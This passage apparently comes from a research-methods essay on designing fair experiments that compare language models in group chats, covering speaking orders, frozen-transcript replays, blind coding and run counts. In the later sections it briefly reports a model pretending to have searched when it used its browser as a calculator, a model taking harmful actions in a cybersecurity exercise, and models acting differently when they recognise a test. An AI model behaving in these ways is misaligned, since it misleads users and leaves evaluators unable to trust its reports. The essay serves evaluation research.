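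*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used the method with language models. It offered each model ten kinds of therapy for 15 invented patients, in ten balanced orders with three runs of each, or 450 runs per model. This balanced the order of options within a question rather than the order of speakers in a conversation. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) is closer to a mixed chat. It had Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discuss questions in pairs and as a trio, and randomised the order.

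Repeating an order over several rounds upsets the balance, because the last speaker in one round is followed by the first speaker in the next. When ABDC repeats, A speaks straight after C, as it already does within BCAD. If each of the four orders runs for ten rounds, A directly follows C 19 times (ten within BCAD and nine between rounds of ABDC) but follows B and D only ten times each. Likewise, B follows D, C follows A, and D follows B 19 times each.

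Using all 24 orders restores the balance. Each model then directly follows each of the others within a round in six of the orders, and between rounds in another two. With ten rounds per order, this happens 6 × 10 + 2 × 9 = 78 times. The 24 orders consist of six sets of four like the one above. A forum user called BEQool lists all six sets in a reply to Shuanghe (2025).

Twelve orders can also be enough if the researcher picks those reachable from ABCD by an even number of swaps. Each model then follows each of the others 39 times. The free R package *crossdes* can generate balanced sets or all possible orders. Within any one run, each model still follows the same model throughout, so the orders are balanced only across the whole set.

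### Four conditions

The full design tests the models in four different group compositions. Each model writes ten messages per run, and the task and the human script stay the same.

| Condition | Members | Runs | Messages | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One model | 64 per model, 256 in all | 2,560 | Character alone |
| Self-play | Two copies of one model | 32 per model, 128 in all | 2,560 | Behaviour with a partner that has the same habits |
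| Pairs | Each of the six possible pairs | 32 per pair, 192 in all | 3,840 | Character in company |
| Full group | All four models | 96 | 3,840 | Role in this group |

The total is 672 runs and 12,800 messages. El Kandoussi spent about $300 on a slightly larger set, but used cheaper models than the leading commercial ones.

In each pair, each model sends the first message in half the runs. Every model meets every other, so the Social Relations Model can separate how a model behaves with everyone from how its partners affect its behaviour. Koster and colleagues explain how to arrange the data, with one row for each direction in a pair, such as A's behaviour towards B and B's towards A. Four models are too few to estimate how much models in general vary, so the analysis should estimate a separate effect for each one.

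Comparing self-play with mixed pairs shows how much of a model's behaviour depends on meeting a different model. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) ran all four ordered pairings of two models, including each with itself, through 12 versions of a debate about climate change, with ten independent debates for each version. Self-play can reveal differences between models even without assigned sides. When Ko and Geiping gave both copies the neutral role of discussant, the models' conversations still diverged in a similar way.

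The full group differs from self-play in both size and membership, so a researcher testing whether the mix of models matters should also run each model in a group of four copies of itself.

### The frozen-transcript test

Counterbalancing makes the models' circumstances equal on average, but in any live run A and B still respond to different messages. The frozen-transcript test removes this difference by stopping a conversation at one point and asking each model many times to write the next message.

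In the newcomer version, the model joins under a new name and has written nothing, so every model can be given the same context, word for word. *LLMs Trust Their Own* did something similar with scripted answers from supposed peers, changing only the group labels and a sentence about membership. But a newcomer has no earlier plan to defend or promise to break, and arriving late may prompt every model to begin with the same polite summary.

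*To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) had models read transcripts of human groups and rate the members, rather than join the conversation themselves, partly because conversations written by models had developed in ways not found among the humans. This design measures how a model judges others, which may not reliably predict how it treats them.

In the takeover version, the model continues as an existing member whose earlier messages it may not have written. This can test reactions that depend on a history, such as how the model responds to criticism of that member's plan. But the model may pick up the habits of whoever wrote the earlier messages.

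*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in long tasks such as shopping, a model can pick up another model's habits from an inherited history. A larger Qwen model normally checked its work and mentioned the budget more often than a smaller one, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it did so barely more often. Replacing the history with a summary reduced the effect, but in a chat a summary would also remove much of the tone the model should be responding to.

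Takeovers can also hide differences in ability. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 finish programming tasks that the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had begun. Haiku alone solved 60.7 per cent of them and Opus alone 79.2 per cent, but Opus solved only 69.2 per cent after taking over. When Opus received Haiku's code without the conversation, it solved 72.4 per cent, so the conversation accounts for only part of the loss.

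The habit under study matters too. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that refusals carried over most strongly from earlier in a conversation, while invented facts carried over least. A takeover is therefore an especially poor way to compare how readily models refuse.

Takeovers are fairer when the model that wrote the earlier turns is rotated, because if every model took over A's seat, only A would be continuing its own words. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models write the last reply in conversations begun by each of the nine, and compared the results with each model's performance in its own conversations.

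Inheriting another model's conversation changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points on a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns. Eighteen of the 72 changes were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance. Most of the variation came from each author's general influence on its successors and each successor's general response to other models' text. If all the models take over the same mix of seats, the authors' general influence affects them equally and cancels out in the comparison. For A to D, this means 16 combinations of author and successor.

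The largest published use of the frozen-transcript test comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted various kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 comparisons, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91.

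These were takeovers, in which a model continued another model's conversations, usually those of an earlier model in the same series. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, which let them separate the effect of inherited conversations from faults in the replay software. Inherited conversations alone would have thrown off any estimate by at most a factor of about 2.5. A switch from Gemini to Claude may be a bigger change than one between models in the same series.

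Both versions measure a single message, so they can't show what happens once the others reply. They also need many transcripts. If replies to the same transcript have a correlation of 0.3, 200 replies to one transcript give about as much information as three independent replies, while 200 replies spread evenly over 40 transcripts give as much as about 91.

Researchers need to take extra care with striking moments. Suppose a researcher freezes a chat just before A's rudest message of the week. That message was selected for its rudeness, so comparing it with fresh replies from B, C and D would be unfair. A has to write fresh replies too, and most will probably be milder than the original.

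### Blind coding and fixed measures

Before anyone codes the transcripts, software replaces the names beside and inside the messages and removes remarks that identify a model. Judges may still recognise a model's style, so they should guess who wrote each message to test how well the blinding worked. Two judges, preferably models unrelated to A to D, independently code every message, and a person checks a random sample.

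The human check can catch systematic mistakes. El Kandoussi's judging models sometimes counted a message that tagged the whole group as a response to the failed member. A human coder noticed this, and a simple rule corrected it.

The researcher needs to develop the measures on one set of runs and test them on another. El Kandoussi used about 35 pilot runs to write the coding rules, then stopped changing the rules and excluded those runs from the results. The plan should name one main measure, the comparison it will test, the number of runs and the reasons for excluding a run. Otherwise the researcher can too easily measure ten traits and report only the three that gave favorable results.

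Publishing a dated plan lets others check that it came before the data. *Invisible Orchestrators* reports that it registered its plan only after collecting the first part of its data, but specified its hypotheses before analysing anything. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* also published digital fingerprints of its prompt and its cases. Changing even one character of either file would change its fingerprint.

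### How many runs

Suppose A and B each get a score in every run, such as the percentage of the model's messages that contain a joke. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of a model's score across runs, and *r* the correlation between the two models' scores within a run. The difference between the scores has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *r*), and the average difference over *n* runs has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)/*n*.

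Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, called 80 per cent power, while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). If *d* is the true difference divided by *σ*, then *d*² = 2.8² × 2(1 − *r*)/*n*, which gives:

*n* ≈ 16(1 − *r*)/*d*²

If a model's joke rate typically varies by 10 percentage points between runs, a *d* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

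| Standardised difference, *d* | Runs if *r* = 0.5 | Runs if *r* = 0 | Runs if *r* = −0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89 | 178 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 64 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 25 | 33 |

The correlation is positive when a run's good humour makes both models funnier, which helps because the shared effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. It is negative when one model's behaviour leaves less room for the other's. If exactly one of four equally matched models leads in each run, their leadership scores have a constant total. The variance of that total, 4*σ*² + 12*rσ*², is therefore zero, so *r* must be −1/3. With two such models, *r* is −1, and detecting a *d* of 0.5 takes 128 runs.

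Pilot runs can provide rough values for *σ* and *r*. The researcher should set *d* to the smallest difference worth knowing about, because the difference found in a small pilot is mostly noise.

In the full group, rounding the 85 runs up to 96 lets each of the 24 orders occur four times. Solo runs of different models are independent, so 64 per model are enough to detect a *d* of 0.5. The 32 runs of a single pair are enough to detect only larger differences (a *d* of about 0.7 if *r* is 0), but each model has 96 runs across its three partners. These numbers are for one planned comparison. Testing all six differences among four models, with a stricter threshold to limit false positives, raises the 16 in the formula to about 24.

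### Does control remove the behaviour?

On Manifund, ampdot argued that Act I's natural setting brings out behaviours that are "difficult to elicit in controlled laboratory conditions", and described its priority as discovering them through "high levels of antifragile chaos". On this view, a design with ten messages per model and scripted humans may prevent the behaviours it is meant to compare. Opus's dark overlord needed a playful visitor, and Gemini's plea for help followed weeks of misclicks, so neither is likely to appear in a 40-message planning meeting.

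This is a good objection to short, scripted runs, but it's weaker against control in general, because a fair comparison depends on how the researcher assigns models to conditions, and the conversation itself can still be chaotic. The operator of a lively Discord server could keep the regulars, running jokes and long threads, and have software randomly choose each evening which of two models appears as Rowan. The members would have to agree to take part without knowing which model they had. Each evening would count as one run, so detecting a *d* of 0.5 would take about 128 evenings, or roughly four months, and longer if one evening's mood carried over to the next.

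Frozen transcripts from open chats also keep much of the realism, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess whether conversations came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests.

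The replays missed some things. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, mostly because the replay software didn't match the real service. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues report that when OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 public conversations, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

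Open chats and controlled runs work best in sequence. People watching an open chat notice something odd and form a hypothesis, which a researcher then tests in new runs. Safety researchers already work this way. After Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions in a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic built a simulated version of the scenario and ran newer Claude models in it.

If the trait doesn't appear in the controlled runs, it may still depend on something they left out. The researcher can then restore missing features, such as a longer history, saved notes or a playful human, one at a time until the trait appears. This will show what the trait depends on, which is hard to learn from the open chat alone.

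### Testing whether DeepSeek is bossy

The AI Village team calls DeepSeek-V3.2 its bossiest agent, but DeepSeek posted the most messages, so it may have had more chances to give orders. In the group of 16, it gave about six more instructions than it received per 100 messages, and in the group of 38, it gave about one more.

The hypothesis is that, when all the models get the same number of turns, DeepSeek gives more unrequested instructions per 100 messages than Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Village team's claim is about a role in a group, but many readers will take it as a claim about DeepSeek's character around others, so the comparison should test the models in pairs as well as in the full group.

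The four models plan a village fête on a small budget. After the fourth round, a scripted human announces that the hall has cancelled. A message counts as an instruction if it tells someone to do something that they haven't offered or asked to do. "Rowan, draw up the budget" counts, but "We need a budget" doesn't. Instructions to the human also count, so the solo runs can be scored.

DeepSeek is the bossiest only if it beats all three other models. If each comparison has 80 per cent power, the chance that all three succeed could be as low as 40 per cent. Raising the power of each to about 93 per cent guarantees at least 80 per cent overall and requires about 24(1 − *r*)/*d*² runs. With a *d* of 0.5 and an *r* of −0.33, that is 128 runs of the full group, or 144 to use each order six times.

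| Where DeepSeek gives the most instructions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Solo, pairs and full group | A general tendency that doesn't need other models |
| Pairs and full group only | A tendency in the company of other models |
| Full group only | A role that these three partners leave open |
| None of them | Something about the Village, such as its software, saved notes or longer projects |

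The researcher can take frozen transcripts from the Village's own chat, stopping at 40 points. The researcher picks these points by a fixed rule, such as just before every fiftieth DeepSeek message, so that bossy moments are no more likely to be picked than others. All four models, including DeepSeek, then write five replies as a newcomer at each point, which gives 800 replies.

For the takeover version, the researcher picks ten stopping points from each of the four models' seats and has every model continue all 40. Choi and colleagues provide a way to read the results:

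share of the habit inherited = (rate in the other model's seat − own usual rate) / (other model's usual rate − own usual rate)

Suppose DeepSeek gives instructions in 30 per cent of its messages and Claude does so in 10 per cent when each continues its own history. If Claude gives them in 22 per cent of its messages when continuing DeepSeek's history, the share of the gap it closes is (22 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.6. Claude would have closed that much of the gap just by inheriting DeepSeek's history, so much of the bossiness would come from the situation. A share close to 0 would suggest that it comes from DeepSeek.

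The Village's agents also click, type commands and read files between messages, which a replay would have to simulate. Williams and colleagues had one model imitate the tools while another tried to tell the replays from real sessions. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, records of earlier tool use and read-only network services, the replays passed for real 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent without that access. An outside researcher is unlikely to have all of this for the Village. It is simpler to request a chat message at every stopping point, which tests how bossy DeepSeek is when it speaks but not how often it would choose to speak.
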